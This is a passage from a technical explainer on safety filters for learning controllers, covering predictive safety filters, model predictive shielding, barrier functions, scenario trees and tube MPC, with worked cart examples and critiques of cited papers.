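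The same paper shows how a small terminal set can grow during operation. Whenever the filter finds a plan, it has proved that the current state is safe. If the planning problem is convex, every weighted average of such states is also safe, so the designer can add all of these averages to the terminal set. In a simulation of a mass on a spring, with a horizon of 10, the enlarged terminal set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps. But the safe set grows only around states the system has visited.

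The nonlinear version learned to swing up a simulated pendulum that must not overshoot. The permitted angles ran from −60 to 185 degrees, with 180 degrees upright, and the horizon was 20 steps. The terminal set contained the states within 30 degrees and 30 degrees per second of hanging at rest, and the terminal controller applied zero torque. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still swinging outwards briefly leaves this set, so the example needs the more general kind of terminal set. The learner succeeded after eight episodes (about 30 seconds of motion) without breaking the limits, while the same learning policy broke them without the filter.

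The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the amount of tightening by repeated random simulation instead of deriving it from the proof's conditions. They recommend this procedure because the theorem guarantees that a small enough model error exists for each tightening, but does not give its size. The resulting filter may well be safe, but the evidence for its safety comes partly from the simulations.

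Minimising the distance to one proposed action can also discard useful information. A learned policy may assign equal probability to passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a single proposal reflects only one of these options. The filter in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) instead minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between its output and the policy's whole distribution. It still solves only one nonlinear optimisation per step.

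### Simulating a fixed backup policy

Solving an optimisation problem at every step may take too long, particularly for nonlinear systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) replaces this optimisation with a simulation. The method assumes known, deterministic dynamics.

The shield computes the state the learner's action would lead to, then simulates a fixed backup policy from that state for up to N steps. If the simulated system reaches an invariant set before it breaks a constraint, the state is "recoverable" and the shield allows the learner's action. Otherwise it applies the backup policy's action. The amount of computation grows in proportion to N. If the simulation runs out of time, the shield treats the state as not recoverable, so an interruption can make the controller more cautious but not less safe.

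Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. An equilibrium policy holds the system at a safe resting point, such as a walking robot standing upright, and a recovery policy tries to get it there. The recovery policy can be trained with reinforcement learning and needs no separate proof, because the shield checks what it would do from each state. If it works poorly, the shield just allows fewer of the learner's actions. Without a recovery policy, the system would have to stay at its resting points.

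The shield is cruder than a predictive filter because it can apply only the learner's proposed action or the backup policy's action, not one in between. Suppose the learner proposes 0.5 on the cart at p = 4 and v = 2. A filter that accounts for the gusts applies −1/15, the nearest safe action, while a shield with full braking as its backup policy applies −1. Both actions are safe, but the shield changes the learner's proposal far more.

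Like any test with a fixed backup policy, the shield can also reject safe actions. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose backup policy is to stop, which prevents collisions only when the vehicle is far enough from the obstacle. The check would reject an action that brings the vehicle too close to stop in time, even if it could still swerve safely.

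Later work relaxes the assumption of deterministic dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data and accepts states that are recoverable with high probability, which is a weaker guarantee. It also reports that the checks take up most of the training time if the shield runs at every step, so simulation is not always fast.

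### When no plan exists at all

All these guarantees hold only if the system starts in a state with a valid plan and the disturbances stay within their assumed range. If a gust of 0.5 hits the cart, the state may fall outside every set the filter accounts for. In that case, the stored plan is no longer valid and the optimisation problem has no solution, so the filter returns no action.

A common remedy is to soften the constraints. The filter adds slack variables ξ_i, which measure how far the plan exceeds the limits at step i. It first finds the smallest total slack any plan can achieve, then stays as close to the learner's action as that total allows. If a plan without violations exists, all the slacks are zero and the filter behaves as before.

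Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, show that this remedy may not bring the system back. Shifting the old plan by one step, as in the proof of recursive feasibility, can leave the total slack unchanged, and nothing then forces it towards zero. They make two changes. The first is to tighten the limits gradually along the plan:

h(s_i) ≤ ξ_i − Δ_i, with 0 = Δ_0 < Δ_1 < Δ_2 < …

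Shifting the plan moves the state planned for step i + 1 to step i, where the limit is looser. Any positive slack there can then shrink, so the shifted plan is better than the old one.

The other change applies to plans that can't reach the terminal set in N steps. For these, the designer needs a control barrier function, which in this paper is a function that is at most zero on the terminal set and that the controller can lower at every step from a larger region around that set. The plan receives a heavy penalty for any positive value of this function at its last state.

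With both changes, the smallest achievable total penalty is a control barrier function. It is zero on a set of safe states and decreases at each step when the system starts in a larger region around that set. If no further unexpected disturbance occurs, the system converges back to the safe states. In simulations of an unstable linear system and of a car that started too far from the centre of its lane, every trajectory shown returned to the safe states.

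This guarantees only recovery, so the system may still break its limits on the way back. Suppose the cart is at p = 6 with v = 3.2 and there are no more gusts. Under full braking, it reaches 12.8 before turning round and is back below 10 at the seventh step. That is a good outcome if position 10 is a painted line, but if it is a wall, the cart has crashed at the second step. Recovery is useful for limits on quantities like temperature or lane position, where a short violation does limited harm.

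### Three ways to represent the safe set

Predictive filters define the set of safe states implicitly. A state belongs to the set if the optimiser finds a plan from it. Schoellig and colleagues compare this approach with two others in their 2026 survey.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the set explicitly. It works backwards from the states that violate the constraints to find those from which the controller can't avoid a violation, much as Bertsekas and Rhodes did. The result is a value function, usually on a grid of states, that gives a close approximation of the largest safe set. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, the cart needs 10,000 points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion. In 2021, Wabersich and Zeilinger put the practical limit for computing such safe sets at three or four state variables.

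A barrier function describes a safe set through a formula. The literature usually takes the set as all states with b(s) ≥ 0, the opposite sign to the one in the recovery method above. An action passes the filter if

b(s+) − b(s) ≥ −α(b(s)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. From a state with b(s) ≥ 0, the next value is then at least b(s) − α(b(s)), which is not negative, so the system stays in the set. The filter has to look only one step ahead.

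The cart has an exact barrier function b(s), which is the smallest value of 10 + 0.4k(k − 1) − p − kv over k = 0, 1, 2, .... This is the margin in the strictest of the cart's safety inequalities. At p = 4 and v = 2, b is 2.4. If α(r) = r, the condition requires only that b stay non-negative after the worst gust, which gives the exact safe action set [−1, −1/15]. If α(r) = r/2, the cart may use up at most half its margin in one step. The set then shrinks to [−1, −7/15], and the cart has to slow down earlier than safety requires.

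That formula was available only because the cart is simple. Barrier functions are hard to construct for nonlinear systems in general, and the ones designers find usually describe only part of the largest safe set.

| | Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Barrier function | Predictive safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set | Explicit, from a value function | All states with b(s) ≥ 0 | Implicit: states with a valid plan |
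| Work in advance | Grid computation, exponential in the number of state variables | Finding a valid b | Finding a small terminal set |
| Work at each step | Looking up the value function | Small problem with a one-step constraint | Optimisation over the whole horizon |
| Size of the set | Approximately the largest possible | Usually smaller | Grows with the horizon and the terminal set |

The computation needed at each step also depends on the system. Schoellig and colleagues note that if the dynamics are linear and the constraints and terminal set are described by flat-sided regions, a predictive filter solves a quadratic program, which is a standard problem that can be solved efficiently. With nonlinear dynamics the problem is non-convex, so a solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists. This is another reason to keep the last plan it found. The barrier filter's problem is convex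 when the dynamics are linear and b is concave, as on the cart, but nonlinear dynamics can make it non-convex too.

For a system with two or three state variables and plenty of time for preparation, few methods do better than the Hamilton–Jacobi method, since it gives nearly the whole safe set and needs almost no computation once the system is running. Planning tends to suit larger systems. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses predictive filters because they generally scale better than either alternative. But a machine that must react within a millisecond may not have time to optimise a long plan, so a barrier function or a short simulation may be the only option.

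The approaches also overlap. A filter can use a Hamilton–Jacobi value function in the same way as a barrier function, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) treats the two together. The predictive control barrier function gets its values by planning. Because these values vary continuously with the state, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest training a neural network to approximate them, so that a one-step check would replace the long optimisation. The guarantee would then depend on the network's errors as well as the model's.

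All three approaches have versions for uncertain systems. The Hamilton–Jacobi method treats the disturbance as an opponent, barrier filters build the uncertainty into their one-step condition, and predictive filters tighten the constraints along the plan. But Schoellig and colleagues list keeping such guarantees as a challenge for the field when a system learns online, its surroundings change and its computations must run in real time.

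## How do scenario trees cover the possible futures?

Even over a short horizon, infinitely many sequences of gusts can hit the cart, so a computer can't check them all. A scenario tree replaces them with a finite number of sequences. At every step, the tree branches once for each of a few chosen disturbances, usually the most extreme ones. Multi-stage MPC is MPC that plans over such a tree.

### Building the tree

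The root of the tree is the current state s. Applying action a under each of the M chosen disturbances gives M possible next states, which are the nodes at step 1. Each of these nodes has its own action and M successors, so there are M² nodes at step 2 and M^k at step k. The final nodes are called leaves, and a scenario is a path from the root to a leaf. The optimiser looks for actions that satisfy h ≤ 0 at every node and bring every leaf into the terminal set. If it finds them, the controller may apply a.

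For the cart at p = 4 and v = 2, the two extreme gusts are −0.2 and +0.2. After a = −0.1, the velocity is either 1.7 or 2.1. The controller will have measured the velocity before it chooses the next action, so the plan can specify full braking at the 2.1 node and gentler braking at the 1.7 node.

The plan must not rely on information the controller won't have in time. If two scenarios have had the same disturbances so far, the controller cannot tell them apart, so it has to take the same action in both, even if their later disturbances differ. This requirement is called non-anticipativity. *Multi-stage Stochastic Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow with Storage* (2021) applies it to power grids by requiring decisions at time t to be equal in all scenarios that are indistinguishable up to t. Mdoe, Krishnamoorthy and Jäschke (2023), in *Stability Properties of the Adaptive Horizon Multi-Stage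 MPC*, instead require equal actions wherever the predicted states are equal, a condition that excludes no safe plan.

Some programs store every scenario as a separate trajectory and add equations that force the shared actions to be equal. *Ellipsoidal partitions for improved multi-stage robust model predictive control* (2025) does this to simplify the indexing.

Without these equations, the test would accept impossible plans. Suppose the cart's velocity must stay between −0.1 and 0.1. A plan with a separate first action for each scenario could cancel every gust and hold the velocity at zero. A real controller has to choose its action before the gust, and the two possible velocities are then 0.4 apart, so at least one is outside the allowed range.

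The opposite mistake is to use one fixed sequence of actions for all scenarios. According to *Tube-enhanced Multi-stage MPC for Flexible Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Subramanian, Lucia and colleagues, 2020), one of the earliest robust MPC schemes did this and lost a lot of performance. If the cart starts at v = 0 and its velocity must stay between −0.3 and 0.3, no fixed sequence works, because two gusts spread the velocity over a range of 0.8. In a tree, the second action can cancel the first gust, so the range stays at 0.4.

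### Why the extreme disturbances are enough for linear systems

For a linear system, a tree that contains only extreme disturbances also covers everything in between. Suppose

s+ = As + Ba + w,

where A and B are known matrices and w lies in a polytope W with corners, or vertices, w^1, …, w^M. Let h and the terminal set be convex. Suppose the tree contains every sequence of vertices, and the optimiser has found an action for each node that satisfies all the constraints. The controller can then respect the constraints for every sequence of disturbances in W.

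The proof extends the earlier argument about averaging two safe plans to show that the real state is always a weighted average of the nodes. Let x_i be the nodes at step k and u_i their actions.

1. At step 0, the state is the root.
2. Suppose that at step k the state is s_k = Σ λ_i x_i, where the weights λ_i are non-negative and sum to 1. Let the controller apply the same average of the planned actions, a_k = Σ λ_i u_i.
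3. Because h is convex, h(s_k, a_k) ≤ Σ λ_i h(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0, so the constraints hold.
4. The disturbance is also an average of vertices, w = Σ μ_j w^j. The next state is therefore

s_{k+1} = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (A x_i + B u_i + w^j).

Each bracket is a node at step k + 1, and the weights λ_i μ_j are non-negative and sum to 1, so the next state is again an average of nodes. The same argument applies at each later step. At the end of the horizon, the state is an average of leaves, so it lies in the convex terminal set.

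The controller needs only the current state and the number of steps taken, because it can use any weights that average the nodes' states to the current state. The averaged actions therefore form a valid backup policy, and the first action of the tree belongs to the safe action set S(s). Gros and Zanon cite Scokaert and Mayne's 1998 paper on min-max feedback MPC for the details of such trees.

The argument also works if A and B are uncertain but lie in a polytope of matrices. The tree then needs a branch for every combination of a vertex matrix and a vertex disturbance. Subramanian and colleagues use this version, in which the matrices may change at every step.

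Step 4 fails for nonlinear dynamics, because the average of two states no longer leads to the average of their successors. Take the machine with the fan, and suppose the actual fan speed differs from the commanded speed by up to 0.2:

z+ = z + 1 − 4(a + w)², with w between −0.2 and 0.2.

A tree with only the extreme errors can accept an unsafe action. At a temperature of 9.1 with the fan switched off (a = 0), both extreme errors turn the fan a little, and the temperature rises to 9.94, which is below the limit of 10. With no error, the fan stands still and the temperature rises to 10.1, which is above the limit.

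A third branch with w = 0 solves the problem for the fan, but in other nonlinear systems the worst disturbance can lie anywhere in W. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (Karg and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the convex hull of the nodes (the smallest convex set that contains them) as only an approximation of the reachable set for nonlinear systems. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) avoids the problem by bounding the errors of a linear model, which restores a guarantee but requires the plan to leave room for the extra error.

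### What the branching costs

With 4 vertices and a horizon of 10 steps, the tree has 4^10 = 1,048,576 leaves, and the optimiser has to choose actions at 349,525 nodes. The cart has only two extreme gusts, but at v = 20 it needs a 25-step horizon, which gives 2^25 = 33,554,432 leaves.

The number of vertices also grows with the size of the system. If an independent disturbance acts on each of six state variables, W is a box with 64 vertices, and two steps give 4,096 scenarios. *Learning a convex cost-to-go for single step model predictive control* (2023) notes that a large, fully branched problem with a long horizon often cannot be solved in practice, even when it is convex. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004) reached a similar conclusion about exact worst-case planning with constraints in general.

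Most branches may not affect the answer. For the cart, the single path with the strongest gust at every step determines it. In general, though, the designer doesn't know the worst path in advance, and which path is worst can depend on the plan.

Several methods make the tree smaller without ignoring disturbances. Subramanian and colleagues split the disturbances into large ones, which create branches, and small ones, which they cover with a safety margin computed in advance. Mdoe and colleagues shorten the prediction horizon as the system approaches the terminal region, which removes whole layers of a fully branched tree. *Ellipsoidal partitions for improved multi-stage robust model predictive control* divides a set with a hyperplane and encloses each side in an ellipsoid, so that branches can represent regions instead of single points.

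### Stopping the branching early

The most common shortcut is to stop the tree from branching after a set number of steps, called the robust horizon N_R. Each scenario then continues to the end of the prediction horizon N with its last disturbance held constant. This reduces the number of scenarios from M^N to M^(N_R). With M = 4 vertices, a robust horizon of 1 gives 4 scenarios and a robust horizon of 2 gives 16, regardless of the prediction horizon. Mdoe and colleagues credit the idea to de la Peña and co-workers and to Lucia and co-workers.

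For the cart approaching the wall, a robust horizon of 1 gives the same safe action set as the full tree, because the shortened tree still contains the worst path. With a prediction horizon of 4, the shortened tree has two scenarios and the full tree has sixteen, and both give the set [−1, −1/15].

The shortened tree, which stops branching after the robust horizon, generally does not cover a disturbance that changes later. It also relaxes non-anticipativity. After the branching stops, each scenario has its own actions and a constant disturbance, so the optimiser can choose actions that cancel disturbances that have not happened yet.

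Suppose the cart starts at rest and must couple to a wagon after two steps, with a velocity between −0.1 and 0.1. With a robust horizon of 1, one scenario has a gust of +0.2 at both steps. The plan coasts first, which gives v = 0.2, and then applies −0.4 to cancel both that velocity and the second gust, so the cart ends at zero. The scenario with two gusts of −0.2 works the same way with +0.4, so the test accepts coasting. But the second gust is unknown when the controller acts, so it spreads the final velocity over a range of 0.4 whatever the controller does, twice as wide as the limit allows. The full tree would have shown from the start that no controller can guarantee a successful coupling.

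*Multistage Economic MPC for Systems with a Cyclic Steady State* (2025), a case study of a gas network, defends a robust horizon of 1 on the grounds that the controller applies only the first action before it replans. Replanning corrects for a changing disturbance, which may be enough in practice if there is room to correct, but it doesn't guarantee that a valid plan still exists. In the coupling example, the controller replans after the first gust and finds no valid plan.

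*Learning a convex cost-to-go for single step model predictive control* describes the shorter branching as a heuristic. Subramanian and colleagues note that the original proposal for nonlinear systems assumed constant uncertainty after the robust horizon and lacked a rigorous study of recursive feasibility or stability. Their own scheme for linear systems, which they prove is recursively feasible and stable, replaces the branches after the robust horizon with sets of states. These sets cover disturbances that keep changing, and the size of the problem grows only linearly with the remaining steps.

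Mdoe and colleagues also give conditions for recursive feasibility and stability for full and shortened trees, which need different terminal sets. In a shortened tree, each parameter value can have its own terminal controller and terminal region, because its scenario no longer shares actions with the others. A full tree needs one terminal controller that stabilises the system for every parameter value, and its terminal region is the smallest of the regions calculated for the individual values. The analysis represents uncertainty with a finite set of parameter values. It bounds the nonlinear error in the terminal region using simulations that start at random states, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those samples.

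### Five trajectories instead of a million leaves

The linear scheme of Gros and Zanon is much smaller than a full tree. It starts from a linear nominal model F_0, which predicts the next state without disturbance, and a polytope W that contains every prediction error. For each vertex W^i, there is a second model that always adds the same error:

F_i = F_0 + W^i.

In their example, W has four vertices, so the optimiser follows one nominal trajectory and four disturbed ones. All five start in the current state with the same action. After that, the disturbed trajectories use

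u_{i,k} = u_{0,k} − K(x_{i,k} − x_{0,k}),

where u_{0,k} and x_{0,k} are the nominal action and state at step k. This is the fixed correction rule mentioned earlier, and the matrix K sets its strength. The optimiser chooses only the nominal actions.

This amounts to a tree with a robust horizon of 1 and a fixed correction rule. The rule prevents the optimiser from cancelling future gusts separately in each scenario, because the correction depends only on the deviation already built up. But the disturbance stays constant within each trajectory.

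Gros and Zanon state that the convex hull of the disturbed trajectories contains the reachable set at every step:

X_k ⊆ Conv(x_{1,k}, …, x_{M,k}).

If this were true, a few trajectories could replace the full tree. As of June 2019, both of their companion papers said that it follows "by simple induction".

### Why the hull can be too small

The induction from the proof for the full tree fails here at step 4, because that step requires every node to continue with every vertex disturbance, and the trajectory that began with W^1 continues only with W^1. A short calculation, which appears in neither paper, shows how much is missing.

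Let e be the deviation from the nominal trajectory. Under the correction rule it follows

e+ = Φe + w, with Φ = A − BK.

If the disturbance can change at each step, the deviation after k steps is

e_k = w_{k−1} + Φw_{k−2} + … + Φ^{k−1}w_0.

The possible deviations form the Minkowski sum of W, ΦW, …, Φ^{k−1}W, which is the set of all sums of one point from each. If the disturbance is a constant w, the deviation is (I + Φ + … + Φ^{k−1})w, where I is the identity matrix.

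The support function of a set measures how far it extends in a direction d. It is the largest value of d·e over all points e in the set. For the two cases it is

- changing disturbance: Σ_i max_w d·Φ^i w
- constant disturbance: max_w Σ_i d·Φ^i w,

with i running from 0 to k − 1. The first is at least as large as the second in every direction, because each term can use its own worst disturbance. The hull therefore lies inside the set of possible deviations, so the inclusion generally runs the wrong way. The two sets are equal only if, for each direction, one disturbance is the worst in all the terms. The hull may still contain X_k if W is much larger than the real disturbances, but then the safety comes from the oversized W.

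An example with one variable shows the difference. Let Φ = −0.5 and let w lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The largest deviations are as follows.

| Steps ahead | Changing disturbance | Constant disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.067 |

Suppose the deviation must stay within ±0.12. The constant scenarios stay within this limit at every step, but a disturbance of +0.1 followed by −0.1 takes the deviation to −0.15. Similarly, a steady wind holds a child's swing slightly to one side, but gusts that change direction in time with the swing drive it higher and higher.

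The problem doesn't show up with the cart and its wall, because there the constant gust is the worst for the position at every step. The hull still leaves out some reachable states. After two steps without feedback, the constant gusts give deviations in position and velocity on the line between (−0.2, −0.4) and (0.2, 0.4). A gust of +0.2 followed by −0.2 gives (0.2, 0), which is not on that line. This state is harmless here, but it could violate another constraint.

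A defender of the scheme could reply that many uncertainties are constant, such as a fixed but unknown slope in the cart's track or a fixed bias in the model. The deviation is then a linear function of a single w, and the hull contains every possible state, so the full tree would be more conservative than necessary.

This reply works for a constant that is added to the state, but not always for one that multiplies it. Suppose e+ = θe, where θ is an unknown constant between −1 and 1, and e starts at 1. After two steps, e is θ². Both extreme values of θ give 1, so the hull of the constant scenarios is the single point 1, which misses the state 0 reached when θ = 0. The full tree also includes scenarios where θ changes sign between the steps, so its hull runs from −1 to 1 and contains every possible state.

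If the disturbances change over time, the designer can keep the fixed correction rule and compute the Minkowski sum instead of the hull. This is the basis of tube methods, which track a set of deviations around the nominal trajectory. Gros and Zanon describe their scheme as equivalent to tube-based MPC, but if the tube covers changing disturbances, the two are equivalent only when constant disturbances are the worst case.

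### The simulation

Gros and Zanon tested the scheme on a simulated system with two state variables and two actions. The state had to stay inside the unit circle, and every run started on the circle, at an angle of 60 degrees. The model rotated the state by 20 degrees per step, whereas the real system rotated it by 22 degrees and also scaled it. In the model, both actions had an effect of 1, but the true values were 1.1 and 0.9.

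They ran a stable case with a scaling factor of 0.95 and an unstable one with 1.05. The rotation matrices, as printed in the papers, have the same sign in both off-diagonal entries. This would make the real system unstable in both cases, so it is presumably a misprint.

The prediction horizon was 10 steps. Before each learning update, the controller completed 30 runs of 20 steps, which gave 600 observed transitions. Each update could adjust the targets, the nominal model, the correction matrix K and the polytope W, but it had to keep all the observed prediction errors inside W.

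The cost fell over the learning updates in both cases. The trajectories plotted for the first and last updates moved closer to the target without leaving the circle. In the unstable case, learning was more sensitive to noise, and Gros and Zanon reduced the step size from 0.05 to 0.01.

Learning improved the controller without making the model converge to the real system, because it changed whatever lowered the cost rather than whatever made the predictions more accurate. It also moved the upper-left corner of W inwards, because that corner had forced the plan to keep a distance from the circle that raised the cost. The correction matrix K changed only slightly and had not settled after 100 updates. Gros and Zanon report the same pattern in the companion paper, which uses the same system with a policy that chooses actions at random within the safe set.

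Learning lowered the cost in the simulated runs while the constraints held, but this is weak evidence for the hull claim. The random noise had a radius of only 0.005, while the corners of the initial W were 0.14 from its centre. Most of W was meant to cover model errors, which tend to persist from one step to the next. Random noise is also unlikely to produce the worst sequence of changes. The simulated scheme had no terminal constraint, so even a correct hull could not have guaranteed safety beyond the horizon.

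The gap was probably modest in this example. If K comes from a standard design that weights state and action deviations equally, Φ rotates vectors by 20 degrees and shrinks them to about 0.38 of their original length. For the initial W, the true range of deviations then exceeds the hull by up to about a quarter, depending on the direction. In the one-variable example, the true range is three times as large as the hull.

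## How do tubes bound the effect of disturbances?

A tube is a sequence of sets, one for each step of a plan, that contain every path the system could take. The five-trajectory scheme of Gros and Zanon can make these sets too small, because it holds each disturbance constant. Tube MPC lets the disturbance change at every step and adds up the effects. It still avoids the branching of a scenario tree by fixing in advance how the controller will react to each deviation from the plan.

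### Splitting the state into a plan and an error

Tube methods split the state s_k into a nominal state x_k, which follows the plan as if there were no disturbance, and an error e_k = s_k − x_k. For a linear system,

s_{k+1} = A s_k + B a_k + w_k

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k,

where u_k is the planned action. The controller uses the same correction rule as in Gros and Zanon's scheme:

a_k = u_k − K e_k.

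Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

e_{k+1} = (A − BK) e_k + w_k.

The planned actions have dropped out. The error behaves in the same way whichever plan the optimiser picks, so the designer can bound it before the system starts running. If each disturbance can lie anywhere in W, the possible errors form the sets

E_0 = {0}, E_{k+1} = Φ E_k ⊕ W, with Φ = A − BK,

where ⊕ is the Minkowski sum. With the planned actions and the correction as the backup policy, the reachable set X_k is a copy of E_k centred on x_k.

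Without feedback (K = 0), a single gust changes the cart's velocity for good and carries the cart further off course at every later step. After k steps, the gusts can have moved it up to

0.2 × (0 + 1 + … + (k − 1)) = 0.1k(k − 1)

from its planned position, or 9 units in either direction after ten steps. With feedback, the effect of each gust dies out if Φ is stable, meaning that its powers shrink to zero. The sets E_k then stay bounded however long the horizon is.

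### How much room the plan must leave

Suppose the constraints are linear, with one row for each limit:

C s + D a + c ≤ 0.

For the cart, the rows are p − 10, a − 1 and −a − 1. Replacing s_k with x_k + e_k and a_k with u_k − K e_k gives

C x_k + D u_k + c + (C − DK) e_k ≤ 0.

Only the last term depends on the disturbances. The plan therefore respects limit i in every case if it leaves a margin equal to the largest value that row i of this term can take:

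d_{i,k} = max (C − DK)_i e over all e in E_k.

As before, e_k = w_{k−1} + Φw_{k−2} + … + Φ^{k−1}w_0, and each past disturbance appears in only one term. The maximisation therefore splits into separate problems:

d_{i,k} = Σ_j max (C − DK)_i Φ^j w over all w in W, with j running from 0 to k − 1.

If W is a polytope, each of these problems is a linear program, a standard problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Each is very small because its only unknowns are the components of one disturbance. Each extra step in the horizon adds one linear program per limit. The cart has three limits, so a horizon of 10 steps requires 27 linear programs, whereas a full tree with two gusts per step would have 1,024 scenarios.

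The optimiser then plans for the nominal system with the tightened constraints C x_k + D u_k + c + d_k ≤ 0. This problem has no more unknowns than planning without disturbances. The controller checks a learner's proposed action a by setting u_0 = a and searching for a plan that satisfies the tightened constraints.

Zanon and Gros use this method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* and credit it to Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001). To adjust K, reinforcement learning needs the derivative of each margin with respect to K. Under standard regularity conditions, the solution of the linear program gives this derivative with negligible extra computation.

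The margins are no larger than this backup policy requires, because for each margin, some sequence of disturbances in W uses all of it. Any unnecessary caution must therefore come from the choice of K or from a set W that includes disturbances that don't occur in practice.

### Computing the terminal set

The plan also needs a terminal set in which the controller can stay within the limits forever. Zanon and Gros use the same feedback there, a = −Ks, with the origin as the target. A state s belongs to the largest such set if it satisfies

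(C − DK) Φ^j s + c + d_j ≤ 0 for j = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

Each value of j gives the condition for staying within the limits j steps later. The margins d_j are the ones already computed for the plan.

The list of conditions is infinite, but usually only the first few matter. If Φ is stable, Φ^j s shrinks towards zero while the margins level off, so the later conditions hold for every state that satisfies the earlier ones. The designer adds the conditions for one value of j at a time and checks, again with linear programs, whether they exclude any more states. Once a round excludes none, no later round will either, and the set is called "finitely determined". Zanon and Gros cite a theorem by Kolmanovsky and Gilbert (1998), which states that the set is finitely determined if the system is stable under the feedback and the origin lies in the interior of the constraint set.

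As an example, put the cart in a corridor from −1 to 1 and let K = (1, 2), so that a = −(p + 2v). The conditions for j = 0 are |p| ≤ 1 and |p + 2v| ≤ 1, because the acceleration is limited as well. For j = 1 they are |p + v| ≤ 1 for the position and |p + v| ≤ 0.6 for the acceleration, which needs a margin of 0.4 at that step. The matrix Φ² is zero for this gain, so the conditions for j = 2 exclude nothing. The terminal set is therefore

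|p| ≤ 1, |p + 2v| ≤ 1 and |p + v| ≤ 0.6.

To check that it is invariant, we write the next position as q = p + v, which lies within ±0.6. The next velocity is −q + w, so the next value of p + 2v is −q + 2w, which is at most 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 in magnitude. The next value of p + v is w.

The interior condition must still hold after tightening. With the gain K = (0.25, 1) and a corridor from −0.5 to 0.5, the position margin four steps ahead is 0.55, which exceeds the corridor's half-width. No state can satisfy the condition for j = 4, so the terminal set is empty even though Φ is stable. Without feedback, the margins grow without bound, so no corridor is wide enough.

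The real state must be in the set at step N, so the nominal state needs a further margin for the errors in E_N. In the corridor from −1 to 1, the nominal state must therefore satisfy |p| ≤ 0.8, |p + 2v| ≤ 0.4 and |p + v| ≤ 0.4 at step N, for any horizon of at least two steps. The formula printed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* presumably contains a misprint, because it adds one disturbance for each round in the construction of the terminal set instead of adding N disturbances. Here it would add only one, which would give the position no margin although gusts can shift it by 0.2.

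### Two gains for the same cart

In the earlier cart example, with p = 4, v = 2 and a single wall at 10, the safe action set is [−1, −1/15]. With the strong gain K = (1, 2), the controller responds to a gust w with a correction of −2w at the next step and +w at the step after, which removes the error completely. The position error never exceeds 0.2. No controller could keep this error smaller, because each gust shifts the position before the controller can react.

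The corrections may need acceleration that the plan then cannot use. If a gust of +0.2 follows one of −0.2, the correction is −0.4 for the latest gust and −0.2 for the one before, a total of −0.6. The plan must therefore reserve 0.6 of the cart's one unit of acceleration, which leaves 0.4 for planned braking.

With the gain K = (0.25, 1), the corrections after a gust w are gentler: −w, −0.25w, 0, +0.0625w and so on. The position error can reach 0.8 in the long run, but the plan reserves at most 0.3 for corrections.

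In the table below, the first action is a, and the plan then brakes as hard as the reserve allows. As in the earlier tests, the terminal set is p ≤ 10 and v ≤ 0, with full braking from there on.

| Steps ahead | Position margin, K = (1, 2) | Planned braking | Requirement | Position margin, K = (0.25, 1) | Planned braking | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | none | 0 | 0.8 | none |
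| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | a ≤ 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 | a ≤ 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | a ≤ 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 | a ≤ 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | a ≤ −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.7375 | a ≤ −1/15 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | a ≤ −0.3 | 0.65 | 0.725 | a ≤ 0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | | a ≤ −0.28 | 0.7125 | | a ≤ 0.195 |

With K = (1, 2), the strictest requirement is at step 5, where the plan reaches 11 + 4a and must stay below 9.8. The test needs a horizon of 6 and certifies [−1, −0.3], three quarters of the true set. With K = (0.25, 1), the plan reaches 9.65 + 3a at step 4. Adding the margin of 0.55 gives 10.2 + 3a, which equals the worst-case position under full braking. With this gain, the test certifies the whole set [−1, −1/15] with a horizon of 4.

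The tighter tube certifies less because its braking reserve is sized for alternating gusts, which require the largest corrections, whereas a steady push brings the cart closest to the wall. Under a steady push, the corrections of the strong gain largely cancel, and from the second step onwards they use only 0.2 of the 0.6 reserved. The cart then brakes at only 0.6 while it heads for the wall. With the gentle gain, the corrections add up to the full reserve at the second and third steps, so the cart brakes with full force until the danger is past.

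| | K = 0 | K = (0.25, 1) | K = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest position error | grows without limit | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Acceleration reserved | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Certified at p = 4, v = 2 | [−1, −1/15] | [−1, −1/15] | [−1, −0.3] |
| Narrowest corridor it can stay in | none | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The best gain depends on the task. With one wall ahead, even the plan without feedback certifies every safe action, because the cart never needs to return to a particular place. In a corridor one unit wide, only the strong gain works among the three. The feedback assumed in the backup policy therefore determines how conservative the certified set is, even though the controller replans at every step and may never apply that feedback for long.

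### Tubes that keep or change their size

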